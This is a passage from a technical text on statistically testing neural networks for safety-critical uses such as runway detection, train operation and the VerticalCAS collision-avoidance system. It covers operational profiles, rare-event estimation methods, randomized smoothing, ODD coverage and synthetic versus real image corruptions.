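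### The effect of the operational profile

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, by Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the German company ITPower Solutions, has a simple example of why the profile matters. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its supplier has promised a customer in Germany an accuracy of 90%. Two testers each choose 1,000 photos:

| Photos | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
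|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Same mix as in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester passes the classifier and the second rejects it, although both have measured it correctly. Either could have obtained 90.7% by weighting the result for each animal by its share in Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about 3 to 4:

$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% \approx 90.7\%$$

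The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the first tester has only 100 photos of dogs and they now count for 43% of the result. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 335 randomly chosen photos, which is equivalent to losing two thirds of the sample. Wiesbrock also cautions that re-weighting changes the significance of a result.

### Probabilistically extended ontologies

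For two animals, the profile is a single ratio. But an ODD with ten attributes of four values each has $4^{10}$ (about a million) combinations, too many to look up the frequency of each one. Wiesbrock's probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) computes these frequencies from a much smaller set of statements.

The ontology divides the ODD into classes, such as "dog, long snout, brown". Each class is an abstract test case, and the PEON assigns it a probability of occurring. Testers draw classes according to these probabilities instead of testing every combination equally often.

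The classes should be fine enough that the failure rate is likely to be constant within each one, a condition Wiesbrock calls the uniformity hypothesis. He admits that nobody can achieve this systematically with realistic resources and recommends making the model as fine as practical.

To obtain the probabilities, an engineer starts with marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each value of one attribute regardless of the others. Weather services publish many of them. Each season has a probability of 25%, and wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of curves, so a few parameters can describe their distribution without a table.

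The engineer then adds dependencies. Some are logical, such as the rule that it does not snow in warm weather. Suppose, with invented figures, that it snows 10% of the time and is cold 30% of the time. If the two were independent, the model would produce warm snow in 7% of cases. The rule sets this to zero, and the marginals determine the rest:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% | 10% |
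| No snow | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Other dependencies are only tendencies. Temperature $T$ tends to rise until around midday and then fall, which the engineer can draw as a curve $F(t)$ over the time of day $t$. Many joint distributions have the right marginals. An algorithm selects the distribution $\pi$ whose probability lies closest to the curve:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{t,\,T} |T - F(t)|\;\pi(T,t)$$

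This is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one arrangement to another. A noise setting then spreads the probability around the curve without changing the marginals.

The software uses these statements to compute a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities of each attribute depend on the attributes it is linked to. Engineers could write such a network directly, but they would have to revise many conditional probabilities by hand if they split one class into two. With a PEON, the software recalculates them.

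However, the marginals and a sketched curve don't determine how often two conditions coincide. If heavy rain occurs 5% of the time and darkness 30%, they could occur together anywhere from 0 to 5% of the time. Suppose a detector fails on 1 in 100 images of heavy rain at night and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1.5 in 10,000 if rain and darkness are independent, but could be as high as 5 in 10,000. Where failures depend on combinations like this, somebody has to check against recorded data how often those combinations occur. Wiesbrock recommends such checks, for example with correlation tests.

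The main example is automatic train operation. The model of a railway line first selects a category, such as urban or high-speed, and then three to seven track sections, each with a length, curvature and direction. A dependency makes gentle curves more likely on high-speed lines. Other parts of the model add weather, signals, stations, forests, road crossings and cars. A draw might specify five sections, the first short and curving left. The software then picks exact lengths, using the range that "short" stands for in the case of the first section.

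An earlier research project, AI-LOK, used a rudimentary PEON to generate scenes for testing a railway object detector in simulators. The example shows that engineers can write a fairly complex profile, but not that the profile is accurate. Many of its distributions are uniform, and the cars do not slow down near crossings. An in-depth trial on an AI system is still to come.

### End-of-test criteria

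A failure-free test protects the user better than the developer. A detector that fails on 1 in 20,000 images is twice as good as a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 images without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula that controls both risks, using the required limit $p_0$ and the failure rate $p$ that the developer expects:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,v(p) + z_\beta\,v(p_0)}{p_0 - p}\right)^{2}, \qquad v(x) = \sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

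Here $\alpha$ is the chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and $\beta$ is the chance of accepting one whose failure rate is at the limit. A standard normal variable exceeds $z_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ with probability $\beta$ (the value is 1.645 for 5%), and $v(x)$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result at failure rate $x$. With both risks at 5%, the detector in this example needs about 315,000 images and is allowed to fail on about 22 of them. The developer needs ten times as many images but has a 95% chance of passing. Both sides must fix these numbers before the test, because a team that keeps adding images until the count looks acceptable no longer has a 5% risk.

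An average can also hide a group for which the system performs badly. Wiesbrock imagines a requirement that a train fail to detect at most 1 in $10^8$ people on the track. Suppose it misses 1 in $10^{10}$ people with light skin but 2 in $10^8$ with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in $10^8$ ($1.005 \times 10^{-8}$, just over the limit), so the system seems to comply. He proposes applying the requirement to each group separately and drawing each group's test cases only from that group's profile.

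At that level, a failure-free test needs about 300 million cases per group. Wiesbrock recommends generating test cases in simulation because labelling enough real ones takes too long. The estimate then applies to the simulator's images, and extending it to real images requires a separate argument that the two match.

### When the profile is uncertain

A profile based on last year's weather may not fit next year's, and an airline may start flying to other airports. Engineers can still bound the failure rate if they can limit how far the profile might shift. Let $s_i$ be the share of condition $i$ in the test sample, $q_i$ its share in use and $f_i$ the failure rate under that condition. If no condition is more than $r$ times as frequent in use as in the sample, then $q_i \le r s_i$ for every $i$, and

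$$\sum_i q_i f_i \;\le\; r \sum_i s_i f_i.$$

The failure rate in use is at most $r$ times the sampled rate. If $r = 3$, the engineers can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in use by ruling out a sampled rate of 1 in 30,000, which takes 89,871 failure-free images.

This bound can be very loose. The first tester's photos contained 10% dogs, compared with 43% in Germany, so $r$ is about 4.3. With a measured error rate of 6%, the bound guarantees only that the error rate in Germany is below 26%, while the actual rate is 9.3%. The bound is this high because it must allow for the possibility that every error involved a dog. It also fails if the sample lacks a condition that occurs in use, because no finite $r$ then exists.

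Sometimes the specification only gives bounds on each attribute, and the engineers cannot justify any value of $r$. They can then divide the ODD into cells, for example four bands of visibility by three of sun height, and test each cell separately. The overall failure rate is an average of the cell rates, weighted by how often each cell occurs, so if every cell has a rate below 1 in 10,000, the overall rate is also below 1 in 10,000, whatever the weights. A bound for every possible profile has to hold in each cell, because the whole fleet might operate in the worst one.

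With 12 cells, the engineers can divide the permitted 5% risk equally among them:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/12)}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 54{,}804 \text{ per cell}$$

The total is 657,648 failure-free images, 22 times as many as for a known profile. With this many images, all the bounds hold jointly with 95% confidence, so if one cell fails, the team can exclude it from the ODD and still rely on the bounds for the cells that passed.

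29,956 images per cell are enough if the team commits in advance to dropping the whole claim after a single failure in any cell. If the claim is false, at least one cell has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more, and that cell has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Even partial knowledge of how often a condition occurs can lower the estimate. In the earlier haze example, with no limit on how often haze occurs, the only safe estimate of the overall failure rate is the rate in haze, 1%. If weather records show that at most 40% of approaches are hazy, the safe estimate falls to about 0.41%.

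Each cell still needs a profile, because the samples inside it must come from some distribution. In the band from 5 to 8 km visibility, for example, most test images might be near 8 km, while most images in use might be near 5 km. The team can make the cells smaller, but each new cell needs its own tens of thousands of samples. To assume nothing about the distribution, the team would need a guarantee for every input, which is a task for formal methods.

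### Multilevel splitting

Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare because it records only whether each input passed or failed. Rare-event methods also use how close each input came to failing, measured by a score that reaches zero at failure. For a classifier, this score can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct class.

Multilevel splitting, which dates from work on particle transmission in 1951, replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. It sets levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ for the score $s$ and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next, starting from $L_0 = -\infty$:

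$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\left(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\right)$$

If one input in ten reaches each new level, six levels describe a failure probability of one in a million. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), adapts the method to neural networks:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
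3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Without the fourth step, the copies would be duplicates and add no information. If the true failure probability is zero, the level never reaches the failure threshold, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

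One test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already settled 500 properties of this network, finding that 172 could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172 and estimated a failure rate of zero for the rest. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

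That saving depends on how rare the failure is. With these settings, each new level costs about ten million runs of the network. A failure probability of $10^{-6}$ takes about 50 million runs, more than the 3 million failure-free samples that would exclude such a rate. At $10^{-12}$, splitting takes about 110 million runs and a failure-free test about 3 trillion. (Fewer moves per copy made little difference on this network, so cheaper settings may be enough.)

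The method also worked on a network with about two million parameters. A run took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with an hour for plain sampling, and the two methods' estimates agreed wherever plain sampling was practical. Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier's robustness during training meant to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1 of the full range. The training also made the network more robust to changes of 0.2, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds, so a good result for one perturbation size is weak evidence about a larger one.

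Other researchers estimate similar probabilities. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) presents a method for determining how likely a random perturbation is to cause a misclassification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites an application of splitting to driving policies with many parameters.

A counterexample found by splitting is as conclusive as one from a verifier, but an estimate of zero is much weaker evidence that there are no failures. The estimate is reliable only if the moved copies spread over the whole region above each level. If the failures occupy a small pocket and no early sample lands near it, the copies may all gather around another region that is difficult but harmless. Webb and colleagues also advise caution where an adversary chooses the inputs, since a failure that is extremely rare under random changes can still be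 easy for an attacker to find.

### A hypothesis test for very small probabilities

Webb and colleagues give no limit on the probability that a reported zero is wrong. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adds such a limit by turning the estimate into a hypothesis test. The user chooses a critical probability $p_c$ and an acceptable risk $\alpha$ of certifying a network whose failure probability exceeds $p_c$.

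The algorithm, called Last Particle, can work with as few as two inputs. It repeatedly replaces the lower-scoring input with a copy of the other, then moves the copy at random while keeping its score above that of the input it replaced. If both scores rise above zero, the algorithm has found failures and does not certify the network. If this has not happened after $m$ replacements, it certifies the network.

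With $N$ inputs, each replacement lowers the logarithm of the remaining probability by $1/N$ on average. Reaching $p_c = 10^{-10}$ with two inputs therefore takes about $2 \ln(10^{10}) \approx 46$ replacements. Individual runs vary, so Tit and colleagues require 64 to keep the risk at 1%. At 40 moves per replacement, that is 2,560 runs of the network. A failure-free test with the same risk would need 46 billion. For $p_c = 10^{-30}$, the number of replacements rises only to 167, because it grows with the logarithm of $1/p_c$.

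Tit and colleagues compared the test with a formal verifier on 45 ACAS Xu networks and five properties, with a critical probability of $10^{-50}$:

| | Verifier certified | Verifier did not certify | Verifier gave no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Particle certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Last Particle did not certify | 0 | 103 | 4 |

They count the nine disagreements as false positives and attribute them to a critical probability that was still too high, which seems doubtful. ACAS Xu has five inputs, and a cube that fills $10^{-50}$ of a five-dimensional space has sides of $10^{-10}$ of each range, which is finer than single-precision numbers can usually resolve. The failures could lie in a much thinner and wider region, or exactly on a boundary, but it is at least as likely that the search climbed towards the wrong part of the space for both inputs. The formulas for the error risk hold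 only in the limit of many moves per replacement, and this experiment used 40. Ten repeated runs did not reveal the problem because they all gave the same decisions.

The stated risk depends on how well the moves explore the input space. An engineer can check this by running the algorithm on networks with known counterexamples and counting how many it misses.

The method is fast on larger networks. For 100 photographs and a critical probability of $10^{-15}$, it needed about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per image and took 14 to 34 seconds. It certified 50% to 81% of the images, depending on the network and the amount of noise. For handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, it certified 85% of the images, while a verifier based on approximations could prove only 22% robust. Some of the images that only the sampler certified probably have no counterexamples, which the verifier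 could have proved with tighter bounds, and others have counterexamples too rare for the sampler to find.

In a later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) use the network's gradients, which show how each input value affects the score. The gradients give the search a direction, which helps in an image with thousands of pixels, where most random changes do little to bring a failure closer. The engineer needs access to the network's internals to use this method.

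The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 lists the methods of Webb and Tit under "statistical reliability engineering". It describes them as unsound, meaning they can certify a property that is false. It also requires the organisation to set the critical probability before the assessment.

### Subset simulation and dependent conditions

The experiments by Webb and Tit mostly use uniform noise, often around a single image. A failure probability of $10^{-15}$ under such noise is very weak evidence of how often the runway detector fails on real approaches. Estimating that rate requires sampling the operating conditions themselves from the operational profile.

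Aerospace engineers already use subset simulation, a close relative of splitting. *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System* (Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel, 2016) applies it to a conventional landing system for small aircraft that has to meet EASA's limits on failure probability. Each sample is a simulated landing, scored by a physical quantity such as how close the aircraft came to leaving the runway. Eight stages of 1,000 landings, each keeping the worst 10%, can estimate a probability as low as $10^{-8}$.

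Dependencies between conditions strongly affect probabilities this low. Suppose that a strong tailwind and a late touchdown each occur on 1% of landings. If they are independent, they coincide on 1 landing in 10,000. If a tailwind raises the chance of a late touchdown to 10%, they coincide on 1 in 1,000.

In *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation*, Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues (2018) use vine copulas to include such dependencies in subset simulation. A copula describes how quantities vary together, separately from their marginal distributions, and a vine builds a copula for many quantities from copulas for pairs. They apply the method to runway overruns, with a physical model of the landing and target probabilities of $10^{-8}$ or lower. Their application has no learned component, but the same approach could supply the profile for one. Like a PEON, it combines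 marginals with a separate description of dependence, although vine copulas are more flexible and harder to read than Wiesbrock's curves.

The dependence model is also the weak point. Records of 10,000 landings contain only a handful of extreme combinations, so an estimate of $10^{-8}$ requires extrapolating the fitted model far beyond the data. The simulation's confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for error from this extrapolation.

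Such studies have begun to include learned components. In *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling*, Beller, Özer and colleagues (2024) assess a procedure that gives air traffic controllers a machine-learning model's predictions of abandoned landings. The risks they consider are aircraft coming too close together and traffic alarms. Experiments with human controllers had allowed far too few runs to estimate how often rare events occur.

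For the runway detector, each simulated landing would require thousands of rendered images, so even 8,000 landings could take a lot of computation. Engineers often reduce the number of simulations with a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the score from earlier runs. *Mitigating Surrogate Model Bias in Kriging Accelerated Subset Simulation* (Braun, Kotitschke and Holzapfel, 2024) addresses the bias this introduces. If the surrogate is smoother than the real detector, it can miss the abrupt failures that the engineers are looking for.

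### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing instead uses sampling to certify that an output stays the same for every small change to one image. The engineer adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer as the output. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the original network.

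Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel, and the winning class gets at least a share $p_A > 1/2$ of all possible votes. If someone changes the image by a total distance $d$ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), the noisy copies shift by the same distance. For Gaussian noise, the winning class must still get at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

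of the votes, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the answer cannot change, as long as

$$d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The bound covers every change within that distance, including any that an attacker designs. Its only statistical part is $p_A$, which the engineer has to estimate from a finite number of votes. The failure-free formula applies to this estimate, so if 29,956 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p_A$ is at least 0.9999 with 95% confidence, and the certified distance is $3.72\sigma$.

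The usual objections to the sample-size formula do not apply here, because a computer generates the noise, so the samples are independent and their distribution is known exactly. No labels are needed either, since the certificate concerns stability. The 95% confidence level applies to each image separately, so up to 500 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Engineers therefore normally choose a much smaller risk per image.

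However, the distribution is a mathematical device, not an operational profile. For a grey image with a million pixels and $\sigma = 10$ grey levels, the certified Euclidean distance is 37 grey levels. Brightening every pixel by one level changes the image by a distance of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$, so the certificate covers a uniform brightness change of only 0.037 grey levels. It covers a change of up to 37 levels in a single pixel, but few operating conditions affect only one pixel.

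Engineers can get a more useful certificate by adding the noise to an attribute of the image instead of to its pixels. If they shift the brightness of the whole image by a random amount with $\sigma = 10$ levels, the same mathematics applies to one number instead of a million, and the certificate covers uniform shifts of up to 37 levels. This holds only if the shifts add up exactly, which they no longer do when pixels reach pure black or white. Rotations need an extra allowance for interpolation between pixels, and fog has no simple formula to add noise to.

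The smoothed classifier also has to run on the aircraft. If it takes 1,000 votes per image at 30 images per second, the onboard computer must run the network 30,000 times per second. Fewer votes reduce the load but make the onboard vote more likely to differ from the certified answer, so the safety argument has to include that risk.

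## Designed tests and coverage of the operating domain

In a designed test, an engineer chooses the test conditions instead of sampling them at random according to how often they occur. The engineer might choose conditions that nobody has tried yet or where the model seems likely to fail. The result holds only for the cases tried. In its 2021 overview, ISO/IEC warns that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance, so the engineer's choice of inputs matters a lot.

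### From an ODD to a list of test cases

Engineers usually start by partitioning the range of each attribute into bins, and every combination of bins forms a cell. Ten attributes with four bins each give about a million cells, far too many to test each one in flight.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values (or every triple) appears in at least one test. With three attributes of two values each, four tests instead of eight are enough to cover all pairs:

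| Test | Visibility | Sun | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | High | Dry |
| 2 | Clear | Low | Wet |
| 3 | Haze | High | Wet |
| 4 | Haze | Low | Dry |

The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 pairs of values, and one test contains 45 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. The minimum is somewhat higher because the tests unavoidably repeat some pairs, but a few dozen are enough. Engineers call a set of tests that covers every pair a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several tools that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. It also describes test sequences, which put the cases most likely to reveal a failure first, in case there is only time to run some of them.

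The method relies on failures depending on only a few conditions at once. No test in the table combines haze, a low sun and a wet runway, so a detector that fails only in that combination would pass all four tests. Testing one value per bin is also less informative for a neural network, because its output can change anywhere inside the bin. In conventional software, all the values in a bin often follow the same path through the code, so one test can represent them all.

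A cell also has to become a concrete scenario, with an exact visibility, a flight path and perhaps other traffic. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe represents the whole ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the possible motions of the vehicle and of other road users or aircraft with an environment, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints remove implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway. Rabe then maps each scenario to the recorded data points that match it, and a scenario with no data points is a gap that needs to be filled. This is doctoral research in progress and has not yet been evaluated on the large driving datasets.

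### The VerticalCAS coverage study

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the VerticalCAS ODD a set of existing simulations covered.

Their method starts by merging similar attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They skipped this step for VerticalCAS because it has only five variables. They then looked for dependencies between the variables. If a dependency follows from physics, the engineer can write it as an exact rule. If it is only a tendency in the data, a statistical model can describe it, but the model doesn't remove any cells as long as the criterion requires a test in every cell, however unlikely. In VerticalCAS, the important dependencies came from the geometry of the encounter.

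For the bins, Stefani and colleagues relied on expert judgement. Relative altitude has bins of 30 ft, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. To reduce the number of cells, they fixed two variables by giving each a single bin:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after fixing two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
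| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine advisories | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

They fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. They left out the previous advisory, which keeps the advice consistent from one second to the next, because it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter.

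Two physical constraints removed more cells. The first is a limit on relative altitude. If the aircraft are far apart vertically and have little time left, they cannot come within 100 ft of each other, the vertical threshold for a near collision. With $\tau$ seconds left and a closing rate of at most 3,200 ft/min, the largest relevant altitude difference in feet is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right).$$

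The limit rises from 633 ft at 10 seconds to the full 1,500 ft at about 26 seconds. The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. Stefani and colleagues consider these non-critical because the vertical separation is growing.

They compared the remaining cells with 1.97 million recorded states from their earlier work:

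| Cells counted | Total | With data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fixing two variables | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the physical constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Coverage fell because the constraints removed 69% of the cells with data. The low figures are no surprise, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but they show that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its breadth. The 1.97 million states amount to 305 per covered cell, while 74,415 relevant cells are empty. The analysis lists the empty cells, so developers can convert them back into altitudes and vertical rates, simulate those encounters and repeat the count until no gaps remain.

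These percentages depend on the bins. With one bin per variable, a single recorded state would give 100% coverage.

Stefani and colleagues note that a single data point is enough to cover a cell, so coverage demonstrates that "the region was tested, but not that the model behaves correctly there". They compare this to Jeffrey Voas's model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the error reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition, so they treat full coverage as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

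### What the exclusions leave out

Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative because it removes only cells that are "provably infeasible or non-critical". The altitude limit fits this description for a level intruder, because it assumes that the aircraft closes the gap at the maximum rate and so already allows for bad advice. But the rule on diverging encounters assumes that the aircraft will keep diverging, although the purpose of VerticalCAS is to change what the aircraft does.

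Suppose an aircraft is 200 ft below a level intruder, descending at 500 ft/min, with 11 seconds to closest approach. Without any advice, it will pass 292 ft below the intruder. If the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the pilot pulls up at 8.33 ft/s² (the gentlest response in the model by Julian and Kochenderfer), the aircraft ends up 208 ft higher than it started and passes only about 8 ft above the intruder. The altitude limit would have kept this encounter in the test set, but the rule on diverging encounters removes it.

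Wrong advice of this kind could send the pilot towards the intruder, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. A pilot may also still be following earlier advice. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* points out that a pilot who responds late could be accelerating in the opposite direction to the current advisory, so an aircraft that is still descending may already be pulling up.

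The rule on diverging encounters also accounts for most of the reduction. Half of the combinations of altitude and vertical rate are diverging, so the rule removes 96,000 cells, and the altitude limit removes another 19,584. The altitude limit alone would leave 152,832 cells, twice as many as in the study.

A safer rule would drop a diverging cell only if no advisory could turn it into a conflict. For example, if the aircraft is 600 ft below the intruder and descending at 3,200 ft/min with 11 seconds left, even the strongest climb advisory in Julian and Kochenderfer's model leaves about 420 ft between them. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) uses a related idea. It calls a region "safeable" if it is safe now or later advisories can still make it safe, and searches for states where the network gives an unsafeable advisory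 although a safeable one exists.

Fixing the intruder's vertical rate limits the result to intruders in level flight. If the intruder can also descend at 3,200 ft/min, the altitude limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 ft, so an encounter at 900 ft is no longer safe to exclude. Stefani and colleagues give this correction, using the sum of both aircraft's maximum rates. The definition of "diverging" would also have to change, because an intruder descending at 2,000 ft/min closes on an aircraft below it that is descending at 500 ft/min.

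Merging the nine previous advisories seems harder to justify. In Julian and Kochenderfer's version of VerticalCAS, each previous advisory has its own neural network. One recorded state is enough to cover a cell, but it runs only one of these networks, so a team could reach 100% coverage without testing the other eight. The previous advisory also affects safety, since the near collisions they found when pilots responded slowly came from repeated reversals of advice.

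Some of these reductions may be unnecessary. Christensen and colleagues ran their nine VerticalCAS networks on all 36,481,185 points of the grid behind the original decision table and found that the networks agreed with the table at 97.77% of points on average. Their system stores the correct advisory for the rest. On an ordinary processor, one advisory took about 46 microseconds. At that speed, testing one input from each of the original 55,296,000 cells would take about 43 minutes, although the table has no answers to check against for times above 40 seconds. Reducing the number of cells saves much more when each one needs a simulated encounter or a flight.

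Testing every grid point still leaves gaps between the points. Christensen and colleagues handle these gaps by rounding each real encounter to the nearest grid point, so their guarantee applies to the rounded encounter.

### Completeness and representativeness

Stefani and colleagues require a test in every relevant cell, however rare its conditions. They contrast their approach with RELAI, a software testing method by Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo that samples inputs according to an operational profile. Such a profile allocates tests in proportion to use, so a condition that makes up 1% of flights gets about 1% of the tests.

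The best argument for completeness is that a rare condition can still be deadly. Collision avoidance systems, for example, exist for encounters that most flights never have. An ODD covers all permitted conditions, and a detector that performs well on average can still endanger passengers landing in one where it always fails. If that condition occurs on one approach in a million, a proportional sample of 30,000 approaches has only a 3% chance of including it. Completeness also doesn't require an operational profile, which may be wrong or out of date.

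Supporters of representativeness can reply that testing is limited. Suppose ten cells out of 1,000 account for 90% of flights. A team that spreads 10,000 tests evenly runs only 100 of them, or 1%, in those ten cells. The overall pass rate is then a poor predictor of how often the system will fail in use. One test per cell is also very weak evidence, because a model that fails on 10% of the inputs in a cell has a 90% chance of passing that test.

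Both arguments are right, but they concern different requirements. A team needs completeness to show that it has evidence for every permitted condition, which is the purpose of EASA's completeness objective. It needs representativeness to show that the failure rate in use is below a limit. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC asks for test data that are both complete and representative. Rabe defines a separate property for each and adds a minimum number of data points per scenario, which would at least rule out claims based on a single test. Even *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, which draws test cases by frequency, lists coverage of all essential scenarios as the first requirement.

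Separate test sets are usually best for estimating the failure rate and checking coverage. If a team adds 1,000 difficult rare cases to a proportional sample and reports one pass rate, that rate no longer estimates the failure rate, and it doesn't show which cells have no tests. A team can combine the sets only if it knows how common each cell is and weights the results accordingly.

As a compromise, Stefani and colleagues suggest that developers leave out extremely unlikely cells if the certification authority agrees. This saves effort but again requires a profile, and estimates of how often conditions coincide are least reliable for rare combinations.

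### Performance drops and minimal pairs

Coverage shows which parts of the operating domain a team has tested. To find out how much a particular condition harms the model, the team needs a comparison. The ISO/IEC draft describes one in which the team applies the same metric to data from expected and unexpected conditions. The model counts as robust if the drop in performance is below a threshold.

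The draft requires the team to set the threshold before the assessment. Otherwise, a team that measures a drop of 4 percentage points could decide afterwards that 5 was acceptable. A limit on the drop is not enough without a minimum level of performance, because a detector that finds the runway in 60% of both clear and hazy images has no drop.

Two datasets may also differ in more than the condition of interest. If most of the hazy images come from coastal airports, the drop in performance might be due to the runways there rather than the haze. A minimal pair avoids this problem because its two inputs, such as the same runway image with and without haze, differ only in the condition under test.

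Comparing individual pairs also shows changes that an average hides. In a hypothetical example, a detector is correct on 980 of 1,000 clear images and on 950 of their hazy counterparts, a drop of 3 percentage points. Haze may have caused 30 new failures, or it may have caused 45 and corrected 15 old ones. Engineers can tell which only by checking the pairs, and in the second case they would want to examine all 45 new failures.

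Under the draft, a team testing with pairs calculates the share of tests that fail and compares it with a threshold that the team has again set in advance. If the requirement is only stability, the images need no labels, so large tests take little work.

The same approach works for text. The draft cites CheckList, a method that creates tests by automatically changing many sentences. A tester can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to a social media post, and check that the output stays the same. Other changes should have an effect. If the tester adds a positive phrase, for example, a sentiment model's confidence that the text is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

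The draft also requires teams to test perturbations separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations. Haze alone might reduce the detector's performance by 2 percentage points and a low sun by 3, but together they could reduce it by 20 if the sun lights up the haze in front of the runway. When the network moves to different hardware, the team should check whether the change in arithmetic affects its robustness. Running the same images on the old and new processors would be a simple way to do this.

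### Synthetic corruptions and real conditions

Nobody can photograph the same approach at the same moment in both clear air and fog, so testers often add fog with software. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published Common Corruptions, a set of synthetic effects such as noise, blur, snow and fog for testing image classifiers. Other researchers later applied the effects to object detection and developed a 3D version. These benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they do not establish whether a model that performs well in synthetic fog also performs well in real fog.

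Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene. All the models had learned from the same dataset, Cityscapes. The team scored them on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated how closely the synthetic and real scores agreed across models, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

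| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison and argues that researchers do not need to collect real images of these conditions.

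This advice is unsafe for an ODD that includes fog. With a correlation of 0.349, results on synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a tester can't choose a corruption by its name or appearance. Even the good result for snow only helps to rank models, not to estimate how often one will fail in a real snowstorm.

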